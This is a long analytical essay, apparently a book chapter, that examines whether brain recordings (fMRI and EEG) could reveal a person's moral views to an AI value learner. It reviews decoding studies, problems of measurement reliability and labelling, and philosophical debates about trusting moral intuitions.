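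In surveys, liberals put more weight on care and fairness, while conservatives put more weight than liberals do on loyalty, authority and sanctity. Hopp and colleagues found that the patterns of brain activity evoked by these concerns also varied with where a person fell between liberal and conservative. This suggests that the signal carries information about the person as well as the story, which could help a value learner. It also means that a decoder trained mostly on liberal students could make more mistakes with conservative users. A questionnaire would reveal a person's politics far more cheaply than a scanner.

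### How wrong

A value learner would get more from how wrong people judge an act to be than from the act's moral category, because the degree of wrongness is part of the judgment itself. Encouragingly, the common signature's average within-person correlation with people's ratings was between 0.77 and 0.90 within each moral category. The specialised models did worse, even on the offences for which Hopp and colleagues had trained them, with correlations from −0.03 for authority to 0.62 for fairness. For breaches of convention, the common signature's correlation was only 0.20. Some of the brain activity involved in judging an act to be very wrong therefore seems to be the same for cruelty, cheating and betrayal.

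A different analysis of the same data is less encouraging. The researchers averaged the signature's score for each story across the people in a group, then correlated these averages with the story's average rating. Across all stories, the correlation was 0.55 for the new people at the same university and 0.60 in Amsterdam. Within single categories, only the stories about sanctity gave a significant correlation in either group. Stories within a category tend to have similar ratings, which makes any correlation harder to find. Still, part of the signature's success probably comes from distinguishing serious kinds of offence from trivial ones, which a language model could do from the text.

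Such a decoder could also use brain activity from button presses. Khoudary and colleagues' volunteers, who appear to be the 27 people from Duke in the table above, read each story and rated it within the same six seconds, using four buttons under the right hand. If each finger always stood for the same rating, activity in the regions that move the fingers would reveal the rating. Visual differences between the stories are less of a worry, because the signature worked almost as well when the researchers retrained it without the brain's main visual areas.

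### Words that clash with the reader's values

EEG is fast enough to link a reaction to a single word, which a chatbot would need. In 2009, Van Berkum and colleagues showed strict Christians and non-Christians statements about moral issues, one word at a time. *Predicting participants' attitudes from patterns of event-related potentials* (Hundrieser, Mattes and Stahl, 2021) describes the experiment, in which a sentence about euthanasia might contain either "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The word that clashes with one group's values fits the other's, so the wording itself can't explain a difference between responses to clashing and fitting words.

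Words that clashed with the reader's values produced a larger N400, a dip in average voltage about 400 milliseconds after a word that is unexpected or doesn't fit its context. They also produced a larger late positive potential, a rise from about 500 milliseconds that researchers associate with attention to emotional material. Leuthold and colleagues found a similar late rise in 2015 when people read about socially unacceptable conduct without being asked to judge it.

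These are averages over many sentences. Andreessen (2023) trained classifiers to recognise individual clashing words in the data from both experiments, and *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* reports that their accuracy was not significantly better than chance. An effect can be clear in an average but hard to detect after a single word. Suppose a clash shifts the voltage by 2 microvolts, while the voltage after any one word varies with a standard deviation of 10 microvolts. Averaging 100 words reduces the standard deviation to 1 microvolt, so the shift stands out clearly. For one word, a decoder that relied on this voltage would be right only 54% of the time.

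Hundrieser and colleagues had more success. Sixty people read 90 sentences on nine topics, such as war, abortion and nuclear power, and answered yes or no to each. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each person and each 10-millisecond slice of the brain recording, using nine tenths of the sentences for training and the rest for testing. The classifiers predicted the person's upcoming answer better than classifiers with shuffled labels, starting 180 milliseconds after the decisive word, such as "acceptable". They also predicted whether the person was for or against the topic, starting 170 milliseconds after the topic word, such as "war".

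The prediction from the topic word is the weaker of the two results. A person who opposes war does so in nearly all ten sentences about it, and Hundrieser and colleagues excluded her few inconsistent answers. Because they split the sentences at random, "war" with the label "against" would usually have appeared in both the training and test examples, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the brain's response to seeing that word. Topics that people supported also had names 1.6 letters longer on average than topics they opposed. The researchers think this difference is too small to matter, but testing the classifier on topics excluded from training would have been a better safeguard.

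The prediction from the decisive word is harder to explain away, because "acceptable" can complete a sentence that a person accepts or one that she rejects. Finger movements can't explain it either, because the words "yes" and "no" appeared a second after the sentence ended, on sides of the screen that changed at random, so participants didn't know in advance which finger to use. However, the most heavily weighted electrodes were on the forehead, just above the eyes, where eye movements easily contaminate the signal. The researchers corrected for blinks and warn that the weights do not show where a signal comes from.

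The EEG therefore probably carries some information about agreement, but a result can be significant across 58 people even if accuracy is low for each of them. If the average accuracy were 52%, with a standard deviation of 5 points between people, the result would be highly significant but almost useless to a chatbot. A system would also need the text of each sentence to tell whether agreement meant approval, since someone who says yes to "war is unacceptable" disapproves of war.

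*Early EEG responses to pre-electoral survey items reflect political attitudes* describes classifiers that used readers' EEG to label survey statements as populist or non-populist. The researchers reasoned that statements which provoke stronger agreement or disagreement should be easier to classify, so accuracy would indicate how much an issue matters to a reader. However, a committed populist and a committed opponent could produce the same accuracy.

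### A pilot with three people and its follow-up

Gherman and Zander (2024), in *Decoding Moral Judgement from Text*, tested the idea with chatbots in mind. Three people watched 16 news clips, each about a minute long, on immigration, racial discrimination, sexism and homosexuality. The clips were meant to stir up feeling. After each one, the participants read ten statements that the researchers had written with ChatGPT's help, but which the participants believed were comments from strangers on the internet.

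The statements appeared one word at a time, and the last word determined the moral position. After a clip about Uganda's laws against homosexuality, for example, one statement said that gay people there deserve "freedom" and another that they deserve "prison". Participants pressed a button to agree, disagree or say that they were uncertain. The researchers expected people to accept half of the 160 statements. The classifiers used the EEG from one of two time ranges after the last word. Gherman and Zander also trained them to distinguish these last words from neutral words in the middle of sentences, such as "concept" and "eventually".

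The larger follow-up, *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, used almost the same procedure. Gherman and Zander chose people whose questionnaire answers showed egalitarian views, so that the hostile comments would offend all of them. They analysed data from 13 people and added a task with factually right or wrong statements, such as the claim that a baby cat is called a puppy.

| Average accuracy | Agree or disagree | Moral or neutral word | Factually right or wrong |
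|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 300 to 600 ms after the word | 50% | 78% | Not tested |
| Pilot, 400 to 1,000 ms after the word | 57% | 77% | Not tested |
| Follow-up, cross-validation | 49% | 78% | 66% |
| Follow-up, held-back examples | 52% | 76% | 62% |

The pilot's 57% average came largely from one person, whose accuracy was 65%, above the 57% threshold for significance. The other two must have averaged about 53%. The 65% is too high to dismiss as luck, but the follow-up gives little reason to expect the same from many people. Only one of its 13 participants passed the significance threshold for agreement, or two after the researchers removed signals from the eyes and muscles. About that many would pass by luck if all 13 were guessing and each had a one in 20 chance of passing. Given how much the 13 results varied, the true average for people like these, with this method, is unlikely to be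 much above 53%.

The classifier's failure to beat chance is more convincing because it could have exploited two differences without detecting anybody's moral view. The hostile comments ended in words like "prison", "punishment" and "harsh", and the agreeable ones in words like "dignity" and "respect". Participants also always pressed the same button to agree. The factual task shows that the equipment and the method could detect some differences between last words, since 12 of the 13 participants passed the threshold there.

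The success with moral words may not be due to their moral content, because they differed from the neutral words in other ways. Every moral word came last in its sentence, after a cross on the screen, and completed the sentence's meaning. The neutral words came earlier and meant little by themselves. Gherman and Zander acknowledge these differences and add that moral words are usually more emotional. A classifier that detected only that a sentence was complete might have scored just as well. A fairer test would compare sentences ending in moral words with sentences ending in equally emotional words about something else, such as illness or football.

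Even if the classifier does detect moral content, at 76% accuracy most of the words it flagged in ordinary text would be neutral, because few words are moral. Suppose that 5 words in 100 are moral, and that the classifier is right 76% of the time about both moral and neutral words. It would flag about 4 of the 5 moral words and 23 of the 95 neutral ones, so only about one flag in seven would be correct.

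The follow-up also left out the most useful examples. Gherman and Zander removed the trials in which people were uncertain or gave an unexpected answer, about a tenth of the total. This made the labels cleaner, but it left only trials in which people responded as the researchers had predicted from the text. A brain signal would be most useful when Lena reacts differently from what her chatbot predicts.

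Riascos-Salas, Villota, Gherman and colleagues propose an experiment that uses a driving simulator instead of text. They would record EEG while people face moral choices, such as whether to sacrifice pedestrians, and ordinary ones, such as which route to take. In some trials participants would only watch, which should remove the effect of hand movements. But the experiment is again designed to separate moral from non-moral states, so success would not show whether a participant approved of what the driver did.

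### Information the brain may not use

An accurate decoder might still rely on information that plays no part in the person's judgment. Ritchie and colleagues argue against what they call the decoder's dictum, the assumption that being able to decode something from brain activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. Their reason is that researchers seldom know which information a classifier uses.

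Their best examples come from vision, where neuroscientists know a good deal about what each region does. Most cells in an area called MT+ respond to the direction of movement, while fewer than half of the cells in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to movement. Yet classifiers decode the direction of movement better from the primary visual cortex, so ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would get their roles backwards. Researchers can also decode the angle of a striped pattern from fMRI, although the groups of cells that respond most to a given angle are too small for the scanner to resolve. The classifier may be using the edges of the picture, or small irregularities in how the brain maps the visual field.

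What information a decoder uses matters for learning someone's values, even when its predictions are right. Ritchie and colleagues point out that people who build brain-controlled prosthetic limbs care little about whether their decoders use the same information as the brain. But the user of a prosthetic arm sees at once when it moves the wrong way, whereas Lena might never find out if a system misread her values. A decoder that relies on an accidental feature of the training material is also likely to fail when the material changes, as it constantly does in conversation.

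Evidence that a pattern of brain activity predicts behaviour makes it more plausible that the brain uses the information in that pattern, though Ritchie and colleagues argue that this is not enough to prove it. In research on intention, support comes from both stimulation experiments and the link between the patterns and people's judgments. Nobody has comparable evidence for the patterns that separate one moral foundation from another, or for the EEG differences between moral and neutral words.

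Labels taken from behaviour can also mislead, because people sometimes choose what they think is wrong. *Neural basis of corruption in power-holders* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 39 people in a scanner decided whether to take money from somebody who stood to profit from a lie. The researchers fitted a model to each person's choices. The average weight on a person's own gain was 16.0 for an honest offer and 10.1 for a bribe, so dishonesty reduced the money's appeal by more than a third. They then examined whether differences between people in this reduction went with differences in their brain patterns. An advantage of this approach is that the label comes from the participant rather than the experimenter's expectations. But participants accepted more than 60% of the bribes, even though they rated taking bribes as less appropriate than taking honest offers.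 A decoder trained on their choices would learn what tempted them, and could label as approved something they thought was wrong.

A better test of approval would give the same sentences to people who disagree about them, as Van Berkum and colleagues did, and ask each reader for a verdict. Engineers could then predict each verdict twice, first from the text and the reader's earlier answers, and then with the brain recording added. Only a more accurate second prediction would show that the recording contained new information about the reader.

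## Repeat measurements and the reliability of a reading for one person

A brain recording that helps predict a person's moral verdicts one day may not help a few days later. Test-retest reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same person agree. If Lena reads the same story on Monday and Friday, and the decoder's output indicates strong disapproval the first time and mild approval the second, engineers can't tell whether she has changed her mind or the recording is noisy. Most imaging findings about moral judgment are averages over groups, and a group average can be reliable even when the individual readings are not.

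### Solid averages from unreliable readings

Researchers usually express reliability as an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is roughly the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from lasting differences between them:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

An ICC near 1 means that people keep their places in the ranking when researchers measure them again, while one near 0 means that the ranking is mostly chance. By convention, values below 0.4 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent.

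A measurement can show a clear group effect and still be poor at telling people apart. Suppose that stories about cruelty raise activity in some region by 1.0 unit on average. People's true responses vary with a standard deviation of only 0.1, while each measurement has an error with a standard deviation of 0.3. In a group of 25 people, the average would be about 16 standard errors above zero, leaving no reasonable doubt about the effect. But the ICC would be 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09), or 0.1, so if Lena scored higher than her colleague, it would be mostly because of measurement error. When people's responses are more alike, the group average is easier to establish, but there is less real difference between individuals to detect.

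In *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020) pooled 90 experiments in which about 1,000 people repeated a task in the scanner. The average intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.40 in the 77 experiments where researchers reported every ICC they calculated, and 0.71 in the 13 where they reported only values above some minimum, so selective reporting makes fMRI look much more reliable than it is.

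Elliott and colleagues also analysed newer scans of 45 people in the Human Connectome Project and 20 New Zealanders, who were scanned again after about three to five months. Across the group, each of the 11 tasks strongly activated its target region, yet the ICCs in those regions ranged from 0.07 to 0.49. The scanners measured the thickness of the brain's outer layer with an ICC of about 0.95, so they did not cause the low values. *Investigating the neural substrates of Antagonistic Externalizing and social-cognitive Theory of Mind* gives ICCs of about 0.13 to 0.37, depending on the region, for the task that involved reasoning about other minds, the closest of the 11 to moral judgment.

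Part of the trouble comes from subtraction. When researchers calculate a contrast, they remove much of what is stable about a person but keep the noise from both conditions. If both conditions vary equally and have the same reliability ρ, and people's scores in them correlate at r, the reliability of the difference is:

(ρ − r) / (1 − r)

With ρ = 0.9 and r = 0.8, two highly reliable measurements give a difference with a reliability of only 0.5. In research on morality, closely matched stories, like those Oaten and colleagues wrote for disgust, make a contrast easier to interpret. But closer matching is also likely to raise r, which makes the contrast less reliable for any one person.

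### Whole-brain patterns and many trials

Kragel and colleagues (2021) replied to Elliott's team in *fMRI can be highly reliable, but it depends on what you measure*. They argued that small samples and dated single-region measures had made the reliability of fMRI look too low. Whole-brain patterns had short-term ICCs above 0.75 in eight studies of pain and in a study of emotional pictures with more than 300 people. Elliott's team had also recommended whole-brain signatures, so the two sides disagree more about how to describe most existing research than about what researchers should do.

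The best evidence comes from a brain signature for pain. Han, Ashar and colleagues (2022) tested it over three intervals in *Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the fMRI-based neurologic pain signature*.

| Time between measurements | People | Painful trials per person | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 295 | About 70 on average | 0.84 |
| 5 days | 29 | 30 | 0.74 |
| 1 month | 40 | 5 | 0.46 |

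The decline over a month may have little to do with time, since those participants had far fewer trials. They were also patients with chronic back pain, and they felt pressure on the thumb instead of heat. Han and colleagues found that excellent reliability required at least 60 trials. By the standard formula for how reliability grows with the number of trials, a reliability of 0.84 from 70 trials corresponds to 0.84/(70 − 69 × 0.84), or about 0.07, from a single trial. The five-trial result was better than this formula predicts, so 0.07 may be too low, but a reading from one trial would still be a very poor basis for comparing people.

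Researchers would struggle to provoke the same moral reaction 60 times, though they can easily deliver 60 pulses of heat. A story of betrayal loses its force on the third reading, and 60 different stories would provoke somewhat different reactions.

The pain signature was also much better at tracking changes in one person's pain than at predicting who would report more pain than others. Han and colleagues conclude that it cannot stand in for differences between people's pain reports. A value learner might not need to compare people, though. If it only has to distinguish Lena's disapproval from her approval, it can use her own earlier readings as the baseline, and a low ICC would not rule that out. Kragel and colleagues make the same point about other uses of brain measures. A low ICC would, however, rule out judging whether Lena's aversion to pushing a man off a footbridge is stronger than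 other people's. Even a system that never compares users needs a decoder that still works several days after calibration.

Better statistics can recover some of the lost reliability. In *Complementary benefits of multivariate and hierarchical models*, people named the ink colours of words in a scanner and repeated the task several months later. The researchers combined decoding with a model that estimates each person's trial-to-trial variation and separates it from lasting differences between people. Reliability was close to the maximum in many frontal and parietal regions. This is encouraging for research on lasting traits, but a chatbot would need less noisy single trials, which the model does not provide.

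The closest result for a moral emotion concerns self-blame in people with depression. Fennema, O'Daly and colleagues, in *Internal reliability of blame-related functional MRI measures in major depressive disorder*, checked how well different parts of the same recording agreed. Reliability was fair for simple measures of activity and poor for a more complex measure of how regions work together.

Asking people can be more reliable than scanning them. *What reliability can and cannot tell us about pain report* (Woo and Wager, 2015) discusses an experiment in which people's pain ratings were more consistent than a measure of connections between their brain regions. EEG readings also vary between sessions because the electrodes never sit in exactly the same place twice and their contact with the skin changes. For this reason, engineers often recalibrate brain-computer interfaces at the start of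 a session. Recalibrating a reading of Lena's moral judgments would mean asking her for a new set of explicit verdicts each time.

### Linking differences in brains to differences in people

Low reliability also makes it harder to find which brain features correlate with which traits. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues examined data from about 50,000 people in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (2022). According to WashU's *For accuracy, brain studies of complex behavior require thousands of people*, the median reproducible correlation was 0.01, while published papers routinely report correlations of 0.2 or more.

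Small samples explain much of this gap. The median imaging study has about 25 participants, so a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.1, any significant positive result will overstate it roughly fourfold or more. Journals prefer to publish significant results, so published correlations tend to be exaggerated.

Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, objected to extending this conclusion to models that combine information from the whole brain. Marek and colleagues had tested such models on the same people used to train them. When Spisak and colleagues used cross-validation instead, the exaggeration disappeared, and samples of 75 to 500 people gave replicable results for five of the six characteristics they tried, including age and general cognitive ability. They caution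 that the data were unusually good and came from young adults scanned on a single machine, and note that models of passing states, such as pain, can work well after training on as few as 20 people.

None of the six characteristics concerned morality, and imaging studies of moral judgment seldom have even 75 participants. Koster-Hale and colleagues compared different people when they linked patterns in the right TPJ to moral judgments, so that link needs a much larger replication before engineers rely on it. Their finding that patterns in the same region differ between deliberate and accidental harm is less vulnerable to this problem, because it compares conditions within each person.

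Results also depend on who analyses the scans. In 2020, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people who were deciding whether to accept gambles. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses, and no two teams analysed the data in the same way. The share of teams that reported the predicted effect was 84% for one hypothesis, about losses and the vmPFC, between 21% and 37% for five others, and about 6% for the remaining three. The teams' brain maps were often more alike than their yes-or-no conclusions, so much of the disagreement arose in the last steps of the analysis. A company could avoid some of this variation by fixing one method in advance. But if it later updated its software, Lena's scores might change even though her brain and opinions had not.

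### Asking for the verdict again

A decoder also needs consistent labels. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to rate six sacrificial dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then asked them again about a week later with the characters' names changed. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.66. For the average dilemma, 49% of people gave a different rating, and 14% reversed their judgment about whether the agent should make the sacrifice. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, so they were not just small movements around the midpoint. Just over half of the participants reversed their judgment on at least one dilemma.

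Some of these people might have changed their minds for good reasons. To find out, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked the participants a third time. Those who had changed their rating once were more likely to change it again, which would be odd if they had reasoned their way to a new view. Less than a fifth of the changes came from people who said that thought or discussion had changed their minds. Most of the instability therefore seems to come from mood, inattention or indecision.

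Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgments about dilemmas and answers to two questionnaires about general moral principles were similarly stable. In six studies reported in *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found that the way they asked people to compare two acts could change which one people judged more moral.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested how consistently people answer the kind of question that engineers use to teach AI systems about values. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Six pairs came up twice in every session, and only five people gave the same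 answer to each of these pairs every time. Individuals gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and about 87% of the time on pairs where people disagreed with one another.

People took longer when they departed from their usual choice, so haste does not explain the instability. They were also less consistent when their other answers implied that the two patients had similar claims. Close choices seem to produce inconsistent answers, as sequential sampling models of moral choice would predict.

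Boerstler and colleagues then trained a separate model on each session and checked how often two models chose the same patient across all possible pairs of patients. The ranges cover two types of model.

| Models compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80 to 83% |
| Different people, all sessions combined | 73 to 78% |
| A simulated person with fixed rules, different sessions | 89% |

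The simulated person never changes her mind, so the 11% disagreement in the last row comes from having only about 60 answers per session. The remaining gap suggests that real people's priorities, or how they apply them, shift between sessions. The answers predicted by a model of Lena from Tuesday would match those from a Thursday model of her only slightly more often than they would match those from a model of a stranger.

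Because Lena's verdicts vary, even a decoder that perfectly predicted what she would say today about a controversial pair of patients would match her usual answer only about 87% of the time. This instability can also make a decoder look less accurate than it is. If a decoder identified her usual answer 80% of the time and its errors were unrelated to her lapses, it would match her answer on a given day 0.80 × 0.87 + 0.20 × 0.13, or about 72%, of the time.

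### Attenuation, false alarms and averaging

Noise in the brain measure and noise in the verdicts combine. Elliott and colleagues give the standard formula for the correlation that researchers will observe between two imperfect measures:

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Suppose that the true correlation between a brain response and the strength of people's disapproval is 0.8. If the brain measure has a reliability of 0.4, close to the average for fMRI tasks, and the verdicts have a reliability of 0.8, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.45, which is 0.8 × √(0.4 × 0.8). The brain measure would account for 20% of the variation in verdicts instead of 64%. If the reliability of the verdicts is instead 0.66, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found for dilemmas, the observed correlation would be 0.41. A strong relationship can therefore look weak when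 the measures are unreliable. Researchers can use the formula to estimate the true correlation, but the correction doesn't improve any one person's reading.

If disapproval is also rare, false alarms are as much of a problem in detecting it as in detecting moral words. Suppose a decoder detects 80% of the moments when Lena disapproves of what she is reading and gives no alarm in 80% of all other moments. If she disapproves 5% of the time, 1,000 moments would produce 40 correct alarms and 190 false ones, so only 17% of the alarms would be correct. A chatbot that apologised or changed its answer at every alarm would usually do so when Lena didn't disapprove.

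Repeating the measurement helps if the errors are independent. If the decoder could read the same moment twice and raised an alarm both times, the chance that Lena disapproved would rise from 17% to 46%. Repetition can also make a weak decoder more accurate. If each reading is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of nine independent readings is right about 73% of the time, and a vote of 25 is right about 85% of the time.

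But readings of one person are rarely independent. Tiredness, a badly fitted cap or a distracting noise can affect a whole session. If s² is the variance of the error that all the readings share and e² is the variance of the error that is new each time, the error variance of an average of n readings is:

s² + e²/n

If the two kinds of error are equally large, averaging nine readings removes only 44% of the error variance, and no number of readings can remove more than half.

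Averaging does not help if a decoder relies on the wrong information, the danger that Ritchie and colleagues describe. A decoder that has learned to respond to revolting details will misread a story about a harmless man with filthy habits all nine times, so the majority vote will be wrong too. Its test-retest reliability could still be excellent, because it would make the same mistake every time.

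## Whether a moral reaction is a person's moral view

Engineers may one day solve the technical problems of noisy signals, bulky scanners and unstable readings. Even with a perfect decoder, they would still have to decide whether the state it detected was the person's moral view.

Lena grew up in a church that taught her that love between men is filthy. She left the church at nineteen and now sees nothing wrong with such relationships. When her friend Jonas married a man, she went to the wedding and was glad for him. But she still feels a flicker of disgust when she sees the couple kiss. She thinks the feeling is left over from her upbringing and doesn't treat it as a guide to right and wrong.

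A perfect decoder of disgust would detect Lena's flicker of disgust every time, but a value learner that treated disgust as disapproval would be wrong about what she thinks. The patients with vmPFC damage show the reverse pattern, since they condemn a fraud but feel little about it.

### The labelling problem

What a decoder detects depends on the labels engineers train it on. If they use Lena's verdicts, the best possible decoder predicts what she would say if asked. That could be useful, because nobody would have to interrupt her. But whenever the decoder's output conflicted with her answer, the engineers would have to count the output as an error, since her answers were their standard of accuracy. If they train the decoder on something else, such as disgust at pictures, they need a reason to believe its output over what she tells them.

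Training on many verdicts can average out Lena's slips of attention, but it can't correct a mistake she makes consistently. If she has always misreported her view of Jonas's marriage, the decoder will learn to predict the misreport.

Engineers might try to avoid this by training the decoder on topics where nobody doubts Lena's word, such as cruelty, theft and cheating, and then applying it to Jonas's marriage. This assumes that the brain activity accompanying "wrong" means the same thing in both settings. But Lena usually feels disgust or anger at the cruelty she condemns, so the decoder could become very accurate by detecting those feelings. It would then indicate disapproval when she saw Jonas kiss his husband.

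The engineers could not tell from the training data whether this output revealed a hidden view or a feeling that she had rejected, because disgust and disapproval always occurred together in the examples. To separate the two, they would need examples in which she felt disgust without disapproving, and they could identify those only by believing her when she said she did not disapprove.

### The case for believing the signal

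Lena could be wrong about her own moral view. Most of her friends would think less of her if she objected to Jonas's marriage, so she has a motive to hide any disapproval from them, and perhaps from herself. A reaction she can't control might then be better evidence of her view than her answer is.

Kluge, Zebarjadi and colleagues (2025), in *Supportive but biased*, give a similar reason for adding brain imaging to questionnaires. People report less hostility towards other groups than they used to, yet biased behaviour persists, and the researchers suggest that hidden mental processes may explain the gap. They measured brain responses to faces from different groups paired with good or bad associations. The responses showed a bias, mainly among participants who said they favoured immigration, but less strongly than others did. This is some evidence that the signal relates to attitudes, but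 the participants' own answers had already shown which of them had reservations.

Sometimes a signal contradicts what people say about themselves. A laboratory at Bar-Ilan University describes an Israeli study in which left-wing and right-wing participants consciously thought badly of each other, but the left-wing participants also unconsciously thought badly of the left. Those participants may have had private doubts about their own side, but someone who has heard her side insulted for years could also easily form bad associations with it and still support it wholeheartedly.

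The case for treating the signal as a person's moral view is strongest when the person has no stated view that it could contradict. If Railton is right that intuitive feelings can contain considerations people have never put into words, Lena's unease at a colleague's joke might be a response to its cruelty, even if she can't yet explain what bothers her. When somebody suggests that the joke was cruel, she may say at once that this was the problem.

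One test is therefore to tell Lena about her reaction and see whether she accepts it as a reason. She would accept her unease about the joke, but she would say that she knows about her disgust toward Jonas and wishes it would go away. A self-deceived person might say the same, so her reply isn't conclusive. Engineers would have better reason to doubt her if she voted against same-sex marriage, or found fault with every gay couple she knew and with nobody else.

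The disgust would add little to such evidence, because someone with Lena's upbringing might well feel it whether or not she disapproved. Suppose 90% of people who secretly disapprove would feel disgust in her position, and 60% of people who sincerely approve would too. If the engineers initially thought there was a 10% chance that she secretly disapproved, detecting the disgust should raise that chance only to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.54), or about 14%.

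### Brain responses and political attitudes

Researchers have compared brain responses with stated views most directly in politics. They play the same recording to several people and measure how closely activity at each point in one brain rises and falls with activity at the same point in another. "Neural polarisation" means these correlations are higher among people with similar views than between people with different views. In earlier studies of Americans and Israelis, brain responses to political material predicted which side a participant was on.

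Zebarjadi, Kluge and colleagues (2025), in *Polarized neural responses to political narratives are sensitive to small variations*, tested whether the effect also appears among people who largely agree. They scanned 40 young Finns who listened to 44 statements about immigration, half favourable and half hostile. After each statement, participants rated how true it was from 1 to 5. Each person's score was their average rating of the favourable statements minus their average rating of the hostile ones, so scores could range from −4 to 4. Since 37 of the 40 people had positive scores, the researchers divided the group at the median of 2.7. The more supportive half averaged 3.3 and the less supportive half 1.6.

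Activity was more similar within each half than between the halves in the left dlPFC and the left premotor cortex, a region involved in planning movements. The differences in correlation were small, at 0.07 and 0.09. Petrova (2026) reported the findings in *Brain scans reveal biological divides based on subtle political differences* as a sign that the biological roots of political division extend to subtle disagreements. But Zebarjadi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the views shaped the brain responses or the responses shaped the views, so the experiment could not show that biology was the root.

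The results for individuals matter more to a value learner, and they were much weaker. The researchers scored each participant's polarisation at each location by how much more their activity resembled their own half's than the other half's. None of these scores correlated significantly with any questionnaire. A score pooled over five locations correlated at −0.32 with support for immigration, which would account for about 10% of the variation, but this was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

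This experiment also illustrates the labelling problem. Zebarjadi and colleagues used participants' own ratings to split them into two halves, so the scans could at best reproduce that split. The researchers warn that social norms may have kept some people from reporting hostile attitudes. If so, some participants were in the wrong half, and the scans alone could not identify them.

Brain activity can also synchronise for reasons unrelated to politics. Matz, Hyon and colleagues (2022), in *Personality similarity predicts synchronous neural responses in fMRI and EEG data*, scanned 66 people and recorded EEG from another 225. Similar personalities predicted similar brain responses better than shared political affiliation did. *Threat and blame frames in political rhetoric about societal issues* reports that viewers' brain activity became less alike when researchers introduced video clips in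 terms of threat or blame instead of neutrally. If Lena's responses differed from her friends', the reason might be that she is more anxious than they are or had read a more alarming headline.

Disgust itself may give some indication of a person's politics. In *Nonpolitical Images Evoke Neural Predictors of Political Ideology*, 83 people looked at disgusting, threatening, pleasant and neutral pictures in a scanner, and their brain responses helped to predict their answers to a political questionnaire. A model built on such a tendency could be right about most people but wrong about Lena, who still feels disgust but no longer holds the beliefs that once went with it.

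Even a reliable measure of Lena's politics would be little help in predicting how she judges a particular act. In one survey experiment, people in Britain and the United States read pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and chose the worse act in each pair. Strong liberals and strong conservatives differed somewhat in the directions that moral foundations theory predicts, but these differences explained very little of the variation in judgments. The two groups ranked the acts in much the same order. They agreed far less when they compared the abstract principles in the standard questionnaire.

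Engineers would therefore have to choose whether to use people's principles or their judgments of cases as labels, even though both could be sincere. Lena and a conservative neighbour could look like moral opposites if the decoder were trained on principles, but nearly identical if it were trained on cases.

### Whether science can discredit an intuition

Lena discounts her disgust partly because she knows where it came from. Singer (2005) defends this kind of reasoning in *Ethics and Intuitions*. He observes that people who no longer believe in Christianity may keep intuitions about abortion, suicide and euthanasia that they absorbed from religious parents and teachers.

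Singer makes a similar argument about the footbridge case, with evolution in place of religion. For most of human history, people could hurt each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling. They evolved strong emotional responses to such acts, but railway switches are too recent for people to have evolved a response to them. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago, so he concludes that people should not trust the difference between their reactions to pushing someone and throwing a switch. He has more trust in the judgment that one death is a lesser tragedy than five, which he considers closer to a rational insight than to an evolved feeling.

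Singer's argument relied partly on slow approvals of pushing, which he took as a sign that some people had reasoned their way past an emotion. McGuire and colleagues later traced that delay to a few unusual cases. Critics also doubt that the judgment Singer prefers has a better origin. Treating people's interests as equally important may have helped groups cooperate, so evolution could explain that tendency too.

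Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, argues that science can affect ethics in two ways. Experiments can reveal which features of a case cause a judgment, and people may then realise that they consider those features irrelevant. Science can also show when people are relying on automatic responses. Greene compares these to a camera's automatic settings, which work well in the situations they were designed for. Evolution, culture and experience have prepared these responses for familiar problems, so he recommends more deliberate reasoning about unfamiliar ones. He thinks this favours some forms of consequentialism, the view that the rightness of acts depends on their consequences.

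Berker had already argued in 2009 that the neuroscience does no work in such arguments. He reconstructs the best version roughly as follows:

1. The emotional process behind the refusal to push responds to whether a harm is close and personal.
2. Whether a harm is close and personal is morally irrelevant.
3. So the process responds to something morally irrelevant, and people should not trust the intuitions it produces.

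The second step is a moral judgment that no brain scan could supply, as Singer and Greene both accept. Berker objects that once this step is in place, the argument would be just as good without the word "emotional". It would not matter which brain regions were active, or whether one process or two produced the answers.

Without the second step, the argument would have to assume that emotional or evolved responses are untrustworthy in themselves. Berker finds this unconvincing, because evolution also gave people the abilities they use to compare outcomes and do mathematics. And to show that moral emotions are unreliable shortcuts, we would need to know the right moral answers, as psychologists know the right answers when they study mistakes about probability.

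Berker also doubts that anyone has correctly identified what the intuitions respond to. In a 2009 experiment, Greene and colleagues concluded that people object most when an agent intentionally harms someone with the force of her own muscles. But participants who doubted that killing one person would certainly save the five were more likely to condemn it, so some may have been objecting to a plan they expected to fail. A defender of duties could likewise complain that sacrificial answers ignore something relevant, such as the fact that the victim is a separate person with his own life.

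Lena's reasoning about Jonas fits Berker's analysis. Her disgust responds to the fact that both partners are men, which she thinks is morally irrelevant. A scan that found the disgust in her anterior insula would not strengthen her argument. Engineers could then scan her while she judged the partners' sex to be irrelevant, but they would need to know whether to trust that judgment too, and Berker points out that such a series of experiments would never end.

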